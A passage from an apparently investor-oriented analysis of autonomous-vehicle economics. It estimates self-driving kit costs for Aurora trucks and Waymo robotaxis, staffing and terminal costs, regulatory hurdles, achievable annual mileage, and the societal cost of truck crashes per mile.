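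Likewise, halving the price of the kit cuts the price of the equipped truck by less than half. Aurora has not disclosed the price of its first kit, but if it was $150,000, a second kit at half that price would lower the price of the equipped tractor from $350,000 to $275,000, a cut of 21%.

It is not certain that the second kit costs half as much to build as the first. A spokeswoman said in July 2026 that it does, but a week later Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, told analysts that the company expects a reduction of more than 50%, in remarks quoted by Trucking Dive. Roush had not yet reached its planned production rate, so any cost per kit that assumes full production was still a target.

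Electrek later called Waymo's $20,000 figure a target, and EV Magazine's *Waymo Debuts the Ojai, Its First Purpose-Built Electric Robotaxi* described it as a target for the bill of materials, meaning the cost of the parts. That excludes the cost of fitting the parts to the vehicle and calibrating them, which Waymo does at its factory in Arizona. It also excludes the cost of the factory and of developing the system.

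Those omissions may explain why the reported prices for the Ojai don't add up to Morgan Stanley's $125,000. The van costs about $38,000 and the kit up to $20,000, for a total of up to $58,000. The 100% US tariff on Chinese-made electric vehicles adds only $10,000 to $20,000, because Waymo imports stripped-down bodies with that declared value. That brings the total to between $68,000 and $78,000, still about $50,000 short.

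The Jaguar has a similar gap. The car cost about $75,000, and its kit must have cost somewhat over $40,000 if the new kit, at just under $20,000, is less than half the price. Together they cost about $115,000, compared with Morgan Stanley's figure of $200,000. The shortfall on both vehicles suggests that the bank included costs that the parts prices leave out, most likely fitting and factory overheads. Or it may have assumed a more expensive kit.

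Rallies' *Waymo’s Ojai Robotaxi Slashes Sensors 42% and Costs $75K Versus $150K+ Jaguars* puts the Ojai's total cost much lower, at about $75,000, which is consistent with the sum of the parts and the tariff. But Morgan Stanley estimates that the Ojai costs $75,000 less than the Jaguar, so Rallies may have mistaken that difference for the total. Until Waymo publishes a breakdown, $125,000 is the safer figure for investors to use.

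Chinese robotaxis are probably cheaper. When Baidu unveiled its RT6 in 2022, it put the cost of the whole car, including the self-driving equipment, at 250,000 yuan, then about $37,000. That is roughly what Waymo pays for an Ojai before adding any sensors. Baidu gave this figure before mass production, so it has the same weakness as Waymo's target. Bank of America Institute reports that hardware costs for robotaxis in China have fallen by more than half compared with earlier models, which is consistent with a low price. A US operator could not simply import these cars at that price because of the tariff and tightening federal restrictions on Chinese vehicle software.

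### Why truck kits cost more

The main reason is probably production volume. Waymo is expanding its Arizona factory towards a capacity of tens of thousands of units a year, while Roush can initially equip 1,000 trucks a year for Aurora. Aurora's first kits were hand-built and costly, according to Quartr's *Aurora Innovation (AUR) 2nd Annual CG Virtual Sustainability Summit summary*, and the second generation has tooling for only about 1,500 kits.

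An older post from Aurora is good evidence that production volume affects hardware prices more than the type of vehicle does. Aurora explained that it used the same computer and sensors for cars and trucks. If a car needs the same equipment as a truck, the difference in price must come largely from who makes the equipment and how many units they make.

In many industries, a product's cost falls by about 20% each time the total number made doubles. Suppose Aurora's second-generation kit costs $75,000 when the company has made 1,500 of them. After four more doublings, to a total of 24,000, each kit would cost 0.8⁴ × $75,000, or about $31,000, slightly below Goldman Sachs' forecast for 2035. The forecast is therefore plausible if carriers buy tens of thousands of driverless trucks, but they may not buy that many until the kits are cheap.

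Aurora hopes its third kit will solve this problem. Aumovio is expanding a factory in New Braunfels, Texas, to make the kit for tens of thousands of trucks, and production should start in the second half of 2027. The supplier is investing roughly $350 million, according to MarketBeat. That adds $17,500 to the cost of each kit if spread over 20,000 kits, or $7,000 if spread over 50,000.

Long-range lidar also makes a truck's hardware more expensive. Most lidars send out pulses of light and time the echo, but Aurora's sends a continuous beam of changing frequency, which also measures how fast an object is moving. Aurora says its new version sees twice as far as the closest competing lidar of this type. Waymo says its own lidar has become cheaper partly because ordinary cars now use affordable units, which gives suppliers a large market. Few ordinary cars need to see a kilometre ahead, so truck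 developers have to pay for developing long-range lidar themselves.

Durability also raises the cost of the hardware. Aurora's second kit has to withstand vibration, dust and extreme temperatures for a million miles. Robotaxis are also heavily used, but a truck at highway speed covers more miles in the same number of hours.

Finally, the truck itself needs more changes. Waymo works with carmakers so that the vehicles arrive ready for its system. Heavy trucks sell in much smaller numbers than cars, and their air brakes and heavy steering gear need backups designed for the purpose, so the engineering cost per vehicle is higher. Volvo plans to build hundreds of its autonomous trucks in 2027, and Paccar is still working out with Aurora how to fit the third kit on its assembly lines. A truck maker that spends $50 million on backup controls and sells 1,000 such trucks has to recover $50,000 from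 each. With 20,000 trucks it needs only $2,500. (The $50 million is an illustration, since truck makers don't usually publish this cost.)

Goldman Sachs' forecasts deserve some scepticism. In an earlier forecast, the bank expected the extra cost of a driverless truck to fall from $150,000 to about $50,000, and the whole truck to cost $1.89 a mile to run by 2030. Its 2026 forecast is $2.03 a mile by 2035. The bank still expects costs to fall a long way, but more slowly than it previously forecast.

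### Kit cost per mile

The table spreads each kit's price over two mileages: Aurora's design life and the roughly 430,000 miles the reference truck drives in five years.

| Kit price | Over 1 million miles | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 (2026 estimate, high) | 15 cents | 35 cents |
| $125,000 (2026 estimate, low) | 12.5 cents | 29 cents |
| $75,000 (half the high estimate) | 7.5 cents | 17 cents |
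| $37,500 (2035 forecast, midpoint) | 4 cents | 9 cents |

Five years is a more sensible kit life than a million miles for a truck that covers ordinary mileage. The reference truck needs more than 11 years to cover a million miles, and the electronics may be out of date long before then. Aurora's first kit went into driverless service in May 2025, and by July 2026 Urmson was saying that the company would phase it out. A third kit is due in 2027. The million-mile column, which a seller would prefer to quote, suits a truck that covers 225,000 miles a year, because its kit would wear out before it became out of date.

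Interest raises all these figures. If the owner borrows $150,000 at 8% and repays it in equal annual instalments over five years, the kit costs 44 cents a mile instead of 35, which uses up the whole 44 cents. Repaying the same loan over 11 years costs 24 cents a mile, compared with 15 cents in the table. At 225,000 miles a year, the cost is about 18 cents a mile.

The backup controls come on top. Every $10,000 of extra equipment on the truck adds 2.3 cents a mile over five years, before interest.

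The expected life of a robotaxi has to be inferred. Goldman Sachs estimated depreciation, the vehicle's loss of value as it wears out, at 35 cents a mile in 2025. At that rate, and with no resale value, a vehicle costing $125,000 in total would have to last about 357,000 miles, and a $200,000 Jaguar about 571,000 miles.

A robotaxi that covers two shifts of the Chicago full-timer's distance travels about 83,800 miles a year, or 419,000 in five years, which falls between those two figures. Over that distance, a $20,000 kit costs 4.8 cents a mile. But if the unexplained part of the Ojai's price is the cost of making and fitting the kit, the installed kit costs $67,000 to $77,000, or 16 to 18 cents a mile. The higher figure is close to the per-mile cost of a $75,000 kit on a truck. In that case, Waymo's advantage is much smaller than it appears from the headline prices.

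A $20,000 kit on a private car driven 12,000 miles a year costs 33 cents a mile over five years, almost as much as a $150,000 kit on a truck. That is $4,000 a year, nearly as much as the owner's time was worth in the earlier example ($4,360 a year). Keeping the car for ten years would halve the annual cost, if the kit lasts that long and its maker still supports the software.

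## Running the vehicle with nobody in the cab

An operator that removes the driver has to pay other people to inspect and fuel the truck and to recover it when it breaks down. This cost is $R$ in the per-mile cost comparison. A rough estimate for the reference truck is 55 cents a mile on a 500-mile route and 32 cents on a 1,000-mile route, compared with $1.028 for the driver. It can be much higher if a rule or a supplier requires a person in the cab.

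### Remote assistance

A remote assistant answers questions when the software can't decide what to do, such as whether it may cross a solid line to get round a parked van. The vehicle still steers itself. The cost per mile, $r$, depends mainly on how many vehicles each assistant covers:

$$r = \frac{w}{n \times v}$$

Here $w$ is the hourly cost of an assistant, $n$ is the number of moving vehicles per assistant on duty, and $v$ is the vehicles' average speed. The table assumes an assistant costs $40 an hour, close to what a truck driver costs.

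| Vehicles per assistant | Truck at 65 mph | Robotaxi at 20 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 cents a mile | $2.00 a mile |
| 5 | 12 cents | 40 cents |
| 10 | 6 cents | 20 cents |
| 30 | 2 cents | 7 cents |
| 100 | 0.6 cents | 2 cents |

With the same number of vehicles per assistant, assistance costs more than three times as much per mile for a robotaxi as for a truck, because the robotaxi is slower and covers fewer miles in each hour of the assistant's time. For trucks, going from one vehicle per assistant to ten saves 55 cents a mile, and going from ten to 100 saves less than 6 cents more. A trucking company therefore doesn't need an extreme ratio to get most of the savings.

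Waymo has to report its remote-assistance stops to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride services. There were 161,824 in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 for every 1,000 miles, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. At 20 mph, that is one stop per car about every ten hours of driving. Hubbard doesn't say how long the stops last. If each takes an assistant between 3 and 10 minutes, and assistants spend half their shift waiting for the next one, an assistant can cover between 31 and 102 cars, at a cost of 2 to 6.5 cents a mile.

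That is probably too low, because a car may also ask for help without stopping, and the operator needs enough staff for busy periods as well as average ones. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars sent requests for help faster than staff could answer them. Some cars blocked junctions while they waited.

The rate was 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters, although Waymo drove 18% more miles in the third. Two quarters is a short record, but it doesn't support forecasts that the need for help will fall quickly as a fleet grows.

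Small fleets pay more per mile because somebody has to be on duty all night. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year and costs about $350,000. At the reference mileage, that is 16 cents a mile for a fleet of 25 trucks and 2 cents a mile for a fleet of 200.

### Work at the terminal

US rules require the driver to check that a truck is safe before setting off and to report any defects afterwards. For driverless trucks, the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, which represents roadside inspectors in North America, has designed a more thorough inspection. Trained staff carry it out before departure and at set intervals on a long trip. A truck that passes can then transmit the result to officers electronically instead of pulling over at each weigh station.

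The sensors also have to be kept clean. Aurora told Heavy Duty Trucking, in *Aurora Heads into 2026 with Big Plans on Tap*, that the cleaning jets on its newest hardware let its trucks run in harsher weather. Someone still has to refill the fluid and remove any dirt the jets leave behind.

Staff must also check the calibration, which is the computer's record of where each sensor points. An error of a tenth of a degree shifts the measured position of an object 100 metres away by 17 centimetres, which hardly matters. At a kilometre, the same error shifts it by 1.7 metres, almost half the width of a highway lane. Trucks therefore need more precise calibration than city robotaxis because they rely on long-range sensing.

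Terminal staff can fuel a driverless long-haul tractor before it leaves. With 200 gallons on board and fuel economy of about 7 miles per gallon, it can travel about 1,400 miles, so it needs no fuel stop between Fort Worth and Phoenix.

If inspection, cleaning, calibration and fuelling take a technician an hour and a half per departure, at $40 an hour the work costs $60, or 12 cents a mile on a 500-mile route and 6 cents on a 1,000-mile route. A terminal yard that costs $500,000 a year (an illustration, since land prices vary widely) adds $68 to each trip with 20 departures a day, $27 with 50 and $14 with 100.

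### Local drivers and breakdowns

Local drivers take the trailer between the terminals and the customers. If each load takes them an hour of driving through the two cities, an hour getting to their next jobs, and an hour coupling trailers and doing paperwork, their labor costs $123 at $41 an hour. The extra miles add about $25 in fuel, wear and the use of a second tractor, for a total of roughly $150 a load, or 30 cents a mile over 500 miles. Most of this cost disappears if the customer's yard is close to the highway and the truck can drive straight in.

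Breakdowns are the hardest item to price. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), a notice from the federal trucking regulator, gives Aurora's figures for 34 trucks allowed to use flashing cab beacons instead of warning triangles. Between October 10, 2025 and January 9, 2026, the trucks drove more than 500,000 miles and had their beacons on for nearly 10 hours in total. If the average stop lasted an hour, they stopped about once every 50,000 miles, and at $1,000 per call-out, recovery would cost about 2 cents a mile.

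The real cost could be several times higher. Heavy Duty Trucking counted only five driverless trucks in regular service in late 2025, so most of the 34 trucks probably had someone aboard who could drive on after a minor fault. ATRI's average of 21.5 cents a mile for repairs doesn't help estimate the real cost, because it excludes towing and recovery.

| Item | Assumption | 500-mile route | 1,000-mile route |
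|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | one assistant per 10 trucks | 6 cents | 6 cents |
| Inspection, cleaning, fuelling | $60 a departure | 12 cents | 6 cents |
| Terminal | 50 departures a day | 5 cents | 3 cents |
| Local drivers | $150 a load | 30 cents | 15 cents |
| Recovery | $1,000 every 50,000 miles | 2 cents | 2 cents |
| **Total per mile** | | **55 cents** | **32 cents** |

Subtracting these totals from the driver's cost of $1.028 a mile leaves 48 cents a mile on the shorter route and 71 cents on the longer one to pay for the kit. Local drivers are the largest item in both totals. An operator that didn't need them would have 78 cents a mile left even at 500 miles.

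### When a supplier keeps someone in the cab

Paying an observer a driver's wage cancels the labour saving and may also cancel the gain in speed. An observer who has to stay alert for a 15-hour run needs rest, so the truck must either stop or carry two observers.

Paccar asked for observers in May 2025, and its chief executive, Preston Feight, said on July 28, 2026, that the company did not yet plan to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks, Transport Topics reported. Aurora got around this for its own fleet by switching to International tractors, but a carrier that runs Kenworths or Peterbilts would have to change brands to do the same. Paccar's position will matter more once customers start buying the trucks themselves.

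According to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026), Volvo and its partners launched a service in Texas in the autumn, but with people in the cabs until early 2027.

### Warning triangles and state permission

When a truck stops on a highway or its shoulder, federal rules require the driver to put out three reflective triangles or at least six fusees (roadside flares) within ten minutes. With nobody aboard, staff would have to reach the truck in that time. At 65 mph, they would have to be stationed within 11 miles of it, so a 1,000-mile route would need about 46 posts. Keeping one person at each post around the clock, at $350,000 a year per post, would cost about $16 million a year. That is 40 cents a mile even if 200 trucks each covered 200,000 miles a year on the route.

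In December 2024, FMCSA refused to exempt Waymo and Aurora from the requirement to use warning triangles (FMCSA, *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation*, 2024). From October 2025 it allowed beacons instead under temporary waivers, and Kodiak used them too. The last waiver ran from July 10 to October 9, 2026 (FMCSA, *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements*, 2026). Just before it expired, the agency granted qualifying driverless trucks a five-year exemption (Garner-Bunch, *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*, October 8, 2026), so their operators can now plan on using beacons until 2031.

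The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers who own their vehicles, questioned whether the beacons are safe. There is little published evidence. No operator had reported a crash involving the beacons by April 2026, but Aurora's 10 hours of use is far too little to show how often other drivers would hit a truck that relies on them. Aurora also submitted two studies, one sponsored by Waymo and one Aurora wrote itself. A serious crash into a stopped driverless truck could reopen the question of whether the beacons are safe.

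California removed its ban on testing driverless vehicles above 10,000 lb on April 28, 2026. Companies can now apply for permits to test and later to deploy, but the first permits still require a safety driver behind the wheel. Trucks must also avoid roads with limits of 25 mph or less unless they are on a direct route, according to *自动驾驶卡车获准在加州高速公路测试 两大公司率先获批* (铅笔如有神助, 2026), a Chinese report relaying TechCrunch. *Kodiak Hauls Produce in California Autonomous Truck Pilot* (Heavy Duty Trucking, 2026) reports that Kodiak has been hauling produce between Fresno and Los Angeles under these rules since September. Each of those trucks carries a driver and a self-driving kit, so it costs more to run than an ordinary truck.

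The Teamsters' lawsuit could still overturn the rules. The union argues that California's Department of Motor Vehicles did not study and publish the economic effects, as the law requires, and gave too little weight to the danger to other road users. Until the state issues permits for trucks without drivers, a driverless truck going from Phoenix to Los Angeles has to pick up a driver at the state line.

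There is no national permission to run trucks with nobody in the cab. In September 2026 the US Department of Transportation published a strategy that outlines future driverless-truck regulations and freight corridors across state lines (Lockridge, 2026, *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking*). In late October, *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) still described a path towards broader deployment. The AMERICA DRIVES Act, which a California representative introduced in the House in July 2025, would let Level 4 trucks cross state lines with nobody aboard. An investor should value a route by the permissions that already exist along it, which are enough for Aurora's routes in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona.

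### How far a driverless truck could go

US truck drivers may drive for at most 11 hours, all within 14 hours of coming on duty. Drivers at carriers that operate every day may also be on duty for no more than 70 hours in any eight days. These limits don't apply to a truck with nobody in it.

Aurora says its trucks cut the Fort Worth to Phoenix trip by 40%, Dnistran reports. That matches the highway time, which falls from about 25 hours to 15 without the overnight rest. The customer's total time falls by a smaller percentage, because loading and unloading add about 3.6 hours to either trip. If swapping trailers at two terminals adds another 2 hours to the driverless trip, the total falls from 29 hours to 21, or 28%.

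Shorter routes gain much less. Fort Worth to El Paso is 600 miles, which Aurora calls a ten-hour haul that is hard to finish in a single day. A driver can legally do it, but a long wait at the dock uses up the 14-hour window. Dallas to Houston takes only about four hours, so the rest rule doesn't affect a one-way trip.

Waiting and a shortage of loads, rather than the legal limits on drivers' hours, keep the average truck at 85,991 miles a year. That mileage takes only about 2,140 hours, while a driver who works 50 weeks a year can be on duty for at least 3,000. Taking out the driver doesn't fix the waiting or the shortage of loads.

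Aurora extrapolates that each truck could drive over 225,000 miles a year, and has also cited more than 250,000. To test those figures, the next table shows how far a truck could go in a year if maintenance and weather kept it off the road for 10% of the time. Each column assumes a different wait at the terminal between trips.

| Route | 2-hour wait | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
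| 250 miles | 337,000 | 200,000 | 124,000 | 71,000 |
| 500 miles | 407,000 | 288,000 | 200,000 | 124,000 |
| 1,000 miles | 453,000 | 369,000 | 288,000 | 200,000 |

It is therefore physically possible for a truck to drive 250,000 miles a year. On a 1,000-mile route, it can wait up to 16 hours between trips and still reach that total. On a 250-mile route, the next load has to be ready within 4 hours, day and night, which few shippers could arrange. If bad weather took another 10% of the year, every figure in the table would fall by a ninth.

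It is less clear that Aurora could find enough loads. In 2025 carriers left a significant number of trucks parked for lack of freight, according to ATRI, and freight rates rose in early 2026 mostly because the supply of trucks shrank, not because there was more freight. Two hundred trucks covering 200,000 miles each a year would need about 110 loads of 1,000 miles a day. Large freight corridors can supply that many, but Aurora would have to win them from the carriers that now haul them, on a handful of routes.

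Freight routes also often carry more goods one way than the other, so the truck comes back empty or waits for a load. If 15% of its miles are empty, a truck has to drive 235,000 miles to sell 200,000. At ATRI's average cost of $2.336 a mile, that raises the cost of each loaded mile to $2.75. An empty mile costs less without a driver, but it still wears out the kit.

### Miles actually achieved

| Trucks | Miles per truck per year |
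|---|---|
| US average, 2025 | 85,991 |
| Aurora's 34 trucks with beacons, October 2025 to January 2026 | about 58,000 |
| Aurora's driverless trucks, late 2025 to July 2026 | 45,000 to 91,000 |
| Aurora's driverless trucks for Werner, extrapolated from a few weeks | over 225,000 |

The second figure is the 500,000 miles in Aurora's report to the regulator, divided by 34 and scaled up to a year. The range in the third row comes from Aurora's running totals, which had passed 100,000 driverless miles six months after launch and were nearly 440,000 by late July 2026. That is about 340,000 miles in nine months, and the range assumes that five to ten trucks drove them.

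Driverless trucks may be able to drive further than these low figures suggest, because Aurora was testing new routes and hardware, and a company with five trucks can't keep all of them loaded. The Werner trucks show that a high pace is possible on a route with plenty of freight. Still, until a fleet of at least 100 trucks has worked for a full year, 150,000 miles is a more defensible figure than 225,000 for investment decisions.

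### Spreading the tractor's cost

The tractor costs the average carrier 28.3 cents a mile, or about $24,300 a year at 85,991 miles. Driving more miles a year spreads the costs that depend on time, such as interest and loss of value with age, over more miles, but it doesn't lower the cost of wear per mile.

| Miles a year | If all the cost follows time | If half does | If none does |
|---|---|---|---|
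| 85,991 | 28.3 cents | 28.3 cents | 28.3 cents |
| 150,000 | 16.2 cents | 22.3 cents | 28.3 cents |
| 200,000 | 12.2 cents | 20.2 cents | 28.3 cents |

The middle column is more realistic, though it may still be generous. The average truck in ATRI's survey is 3.6 years old and, at average annual mileage, has covered about 310,000 miles. A truck driven 200,000 miles a year reaches that mileage in 19 months. A used-truck buyer would pay somewhat more for it than for an older truck with the same mileage, but its engine and axles are just as worn. The saving at 200,000 miles a year is then about 8 cents a mile, half of what simple division gives.

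Other costs per mile hardly fall at all. Repairs and tyres together cost 26.5 cents a mile, or $53,000 per truck at 200,000 miles a year. The trailer costs 12.1 cents a mile, but a busier tractor doesn't make trailers load any faster, so a tractor that does twice the work needs roughly twice as many trailers.

Who gains from higher mileage depends on the contract. Aurora aims to charge at least 85 cents a mile for driver-as-a-service, according to 中财网. The fee per mile stays the same however far the truck drives, so at that rate a carrier would pay Aurora $170,000 for 200,000 miles a year. The carrier's gain from the extra miles would be mostly the 8 cents saved on the tractor. Aurora would collect more fees from each kit, and the carrier's tractor would wear out sooner.

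### Robotaxis: depots, peaks and empty miles

A ride-hailing driver cleans the car, fills the tank and parks at home, and Uber doesn't pay separately for any of it, whereas a robotaxi operator needs depots, chargers and cleaning crews.

The cost per mile depends on how far each car drives. Waymo's cars covered 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. If its fleet there was about 2,100 cars, the minimum in Bloomberg's estimate for San Francisco and Los Angeles, each car drove about 172 miles a day, or 63,000 miles a year. A larger fleet would mean fewer miles per car. A car driven by humans for two full-time shifts would cover about 83,800 miles a year, so the robotaxis do not yet drive more than that, even though they can run all night.

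Suppose each car needs half an hour of cleaning and charging work a day at $30 an hour, and a depot space with a charger costs $15 a day. At 172 miles a day, the work and the depot space each add about 9 cents a mile. Remote assistance adds about 4 cents, for a total of about 21 cents a mile after rounding. Electricity is an additional cost, but it replaces the petrol that a human driver would buy.

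Only miles with a passenger earn money. Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. Dividing the 21 cents by the 52.1% of miles that did have a rider gives about 41 cents per passenger mile, still well below the cost of a human driver's labour. That labour costs between 78 cents and $1.24 per passenger mile if drivers have a rider for 71.7% of their miles, as they did in Minneapolis–St Paul.

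The same arithmetic applies to all the car's other costs. For a robotaxi that costs $1 a mile to run, the rise in empty miles between the two quarters raised the cost per passenger mile from $1.70 to $1.92. Remote assistance costs as much per mile when the car is empty, because the number of stops depends on miles driven, not rides.

Hubbard suggests that the share of empty miles may have risen because Waymo added cars faster than riders or sent cars into areas it was about to open. Cars may also have been poorly distributed while freeway service was only partly back after a pause of more than two months. Ridership was weak in July and August, when freeway access was returning gradually, and reached a record in September. If the pause was a main cause, Waymo's suspension of all freeway rides in November could push the empty share up again. Before the rise, the share of miles with a passenger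 had climbed from 45% to about 58% as the service matured, so the third-quarter level may not last.

Some robotaxis will sit idle in any case, because people don't travel evenly through the day. If a city needs 1,000 cars at six in the evening and 100 at four in the morning, an operator that buys 1,000 will have most of them idle at night. A $125,000 robotaxi that lasts five years costs $25,000 a year, or 76 cents per passenger mile at Waymo's average mileage and share of miles with riders. A car bought only for a four-hour peak each day covers 29,200 miles a year at 20 mph, which raises the cost to $1.64 per passenger mile at the same share.

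At the peak, an operator can accept longer waits, charge more, or leave the trips to human drivers, who bring their own cars and go home afterwards. The last option is easy under Waymo's arrangement with Uber in Austin and Atlanta, because the same app can send either kind of car. Peaks are less of a problem for trucks, because freight can usually wait a few hours, and a truck that leaves at midnight can still reach a dock when it opens.

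A private car needs no depot, and its owner cleans it, but it would still need remote assistance. At Waymo's rate of stops, a car driven 12,000 miles a year would need help about 59 times. At 2 to 6.5 cents a mile, that assistance would cost the carmaker $240 to $780 a year for as long as the owner keeps the car.

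## Estimating the harm when a truck or car fails

Crashes involving large trucks cost US society about 39 cents per mile driven by those trucks in 2023. The nearest comparable figure for all other traffic is about 42 cents. A loaded tractor-trailer carries 20 times the energy of a car at the same speed, but trucks crash less often per mile, and only a small part of a truck's energy goes into the car it hits. Both figures are for human driving. A driverless truck can also fail in ways a human-driven truck does not, and one software fault can affect every truck in a fleet.

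### Energy and speed change

A moving vehicle's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$$

At 65 mph (29.1 m/s), the 36,300 kg reference truck carries 15.3 megajoules (MJ) of kinetic energy and the 1,810 kg reference car carries 0.77 MJ. A robotaxi driving in a city at 35 mph carries 0.22 MJ, about 1/69 of the highway truck's energy.

The injuries of people in a struck car depend mainly on how much the car's speed changes during the impact, which lasts around a tenth of a second. Momentum, mass times speed, stays the same in a collision. If a truck of mass $M$ travelling at speed $v$ hits a stopped car of mass $m$, and the two move off together at speed $v_f$, then

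$$Mv = (M+m)\,v_f \quad\Rightarrow\quad v_f = \frac{M}{M+m}\,v = \frac{80{,}000}{84{,}000}\times 65 = 61.9 \text{ mph}$$

The truck throws the car to about 62 mph and loses about 3 mph itself. The same equation gives the other cases:

| Crash | Speed change of the car that is hit or hits the truck | Speed change of the other vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Truck at 65 mph hits a stopped car | 62 mph | 3 mph |
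| Car at 65 mph hits a stopped truck | 62 mph | 3 mph |
| Truck and car meet head-on, both at 65 mph | 124 mph | 6 mph |
| Car at 65 mph hits a stopped car | 32.5 mph | 32.5 mph |
| Robotaxi at 35 mph hits a stopped car | 17.5 mph | 17.5 mph |

A truck 20 times heavier than a car therefore causes only 1.9 times the speed change that another car would cause. The struck car can't end up going faster than the truck, so extra weight soon makes little difference. An empty tractor-trailer weighing 35,000 lb would still push the car to 58 mph.

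An energy calculation gives the same answer. When the truck hits the stopped car, 0.73 MJ goes into crushing metal, about 5% of the truck's kinetic energy. When a car hits the stopped car at the same speed, 0.38 MJ goes into crushing metal.

After hitting the car, the truck still has 13.9 MJ of energy, which endangers everyone further along the road. If it ran into a queue of stopped cars without braking, it would still be doing 52 mph after the fifth. Late braking helps less than one might expect, because energy depends on the square of speed. A truck that brakes over only half the distance it needs to stop still arrives at 46 mph.

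These calculations assume that the vehicles collide squarely and stick together. But a car often slides under a truck, because trucks ride higher. The truck then hits the windscreen and roof instead of the parts of the car designed to crumple, so even a modest change in speed can kill the car's occupants. The vehicle's weight hardly affects a pedestrian's injuries, because cars and trucks both far outweigh a person. Speed and the shape of the vehicle's front matter much more.

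### What the crash counts show

Large trucks drove 10% of all vehicle miles in the United States in 2024, according to *Large Trucks* (2026), a fact sheet from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. They made up 9% of the vehicles in fatal crashes but only 5% of those in less serious ones. Per mile, a large truck was therefore about half as likely as the average vehicle to be in a less serious crash and almost as likely to be in a fatal one. When a large truck crashed, the crash was nearly twice as likely as average to kill someone.

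Trucks probably have fewer of the less serious crashes because they spend more of their time on highways, away from junctions and parked cars, and because their drivers are professionals. Only 4% of the truck drivers in fatal crashes were over the legal alcohol limit for ordinary drivers, compared with 25% of car drivers.

Large trucks, cars and light trucks (pickups, vans and SUVs) are involved in fatal crashes at similar rates per mile. NHTSA's 2024 figures are 1.58 large trucks, 1.68 cars and 1.32 light trucks per 100 million miles driven by each type. At the large-truck rate, one truck driving 85,991 miles a year would be in a fatal crash about once in 740 years. A fleet of 200 trucks each driving 150,000 miles a year would be in one about every two years, even if the software drove as safely as today's drivers, so investors would need to plan for deaths.

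Crashes involving large trucks kill more people per mile than crashes in other traffic, but injure fewer. In 2024 they killed 5,340 people, or 14% of all road deaths. That is 1.62 deaths per 100 million truck miles, against 1.14 per 100 million miles for all other traffic. The injury rate is 49 people per 100 million truck miles, against 76 for all other traffic.

Most people killed in large-truck crashes are outside the truck, as expected from the speed changes. *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, reports that 96% of the 2,606 vehicle occupants killed in two-vehicle crashes between a large truck and a passenger vehicle were in the passenger vehicle. Across all large-truck crashes, 17% of those killed were in trucks and the rest were other road users.

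Automating trucks so that no one rides in them would eliminate truck-occupant deaths. In 2024, 920 truck occupants died, 560 of them in crashes that involved no other vehicle. The government values preventing a death at $13.2 million, so those 920 deaths come to 3.7 cents per truck mile. Even if every large truck had an empty cab, the saving from preventing these deaths would be no more than that.

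Of the 2,511 passenger-vehicle occupants who died in those two-vehicle crashes, 149 (6%) were in vehicles that a truck hit from behind, although a truck running into the back of a stopped car is the classic fear about driverless trucks. Head-on crashes killed 791, and 651 died when the front of a truck hit the side of their vehicle. Many of those crashes must have happened on undivided roads and at junctions, which a truck running between highway terminals mostly avoids. Only 30% of deaths in large-truck crashes occurred on interstates and freeways. Another 493 people died when their own vehicle ran into the back of a truck, a risk that matters a great deal for a truck that has to stop on the road.

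### Putting a price on the harm

In cost-benefit analysis, governments compare deaths, injuries and damage by converting them all into money. The value of a statistical life is the amount they assign to preventing one death, based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,320 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.2 million to prevent one expected death. The current US figure is $13.2 million, according to FMCSA.

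FMCSA's *Crash Cost Methodology* uses this value to price truck crashes. Police grade injuries on a coarse five-step scale, so the agency first converts their reports to a seven-step medical scale. It then values each injury as a fraction of a life. A critical injury counts as 0.593 (about $7.8 million) and a minor one as 0.003 (about $40,000). The agency adds medical bills, lost work, legal costs, property damage and the cost of delays to other traffic. The totals, in 2023 dollars, are $49,398 for a crash without injury, $326,810 for one with an injury and $15.23 million for a fatal one.

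The estimate for a fatal crash is higher than the value of one life mainly because some crashes kill more than one person. Fatal truck crashes in 2023 killed an average of 1.12 people, and those deaths account for about $14.8 million of the $15.23 million. These are costs to society, and few families receive close to that amount.

Multiplying these costs by the number of crashes and dividing by the miles driven gives a cost per truck mile. FMCSA counted 495,356 large-truck crashes in 2023, 4,896 of them fatal. It doesn't report how many of the others caused injuries, but the share was probably about 22%, based on NHTSA's counts of the trucks involved. Large trucks drove 329.9 billion miles that year.

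For cars, the closest available estimate subtracts truck crashes and truck miles from the 2023 US totals and applies the same cost per crash. The crash total comes from NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026).

| 2023 | Large-truck crashes | Cost per truck mile | All other crashes | Cost per other vehicle mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 4,896 | 22.6 cents | 32,873 | 17.2 cents |
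| Injury | about 107,500 | 10.6 cents | about 1,589,800 | 17.8 cents |
| No injury | about 383,000 | 5.7 cents | about 4,020,500 | 6.8 cents |
| **Total** | **495,356** | **39 cents** | **about 5,643,100** | **42 cents** |

That comes to about $33,500 a year for the reference truck, $26,000 for a robotaxi driving 63,000 miles and $5,000 for a private car driving 12,000. The truck's 39 cents a mile is nearly four times what the average carrier pays in insurance premiums.

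The truck figure includes medium trucks such as delivery vans. In 2024, 1.3% of the heavy trucks (above 26,000 lb) involved in crashes were in fatal ones, compared with 0.7% of the medium trucks, so a tractor-trailer crash costs more than the average truck crash. But long-haul tractor-trailers also drive more of their miles on interstates, where crashes are rarer. Correcting for severity would raise the figure, while correcting for road type would lower it.

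The estimate also attributes every crash involving a truck to the truck, even when a car driver caused it. If trucks caused half the harm, their share would cost about 20 cents a mile. Better software could also prevent some, but not all, of the other half by braking when another driver makes a mistake.

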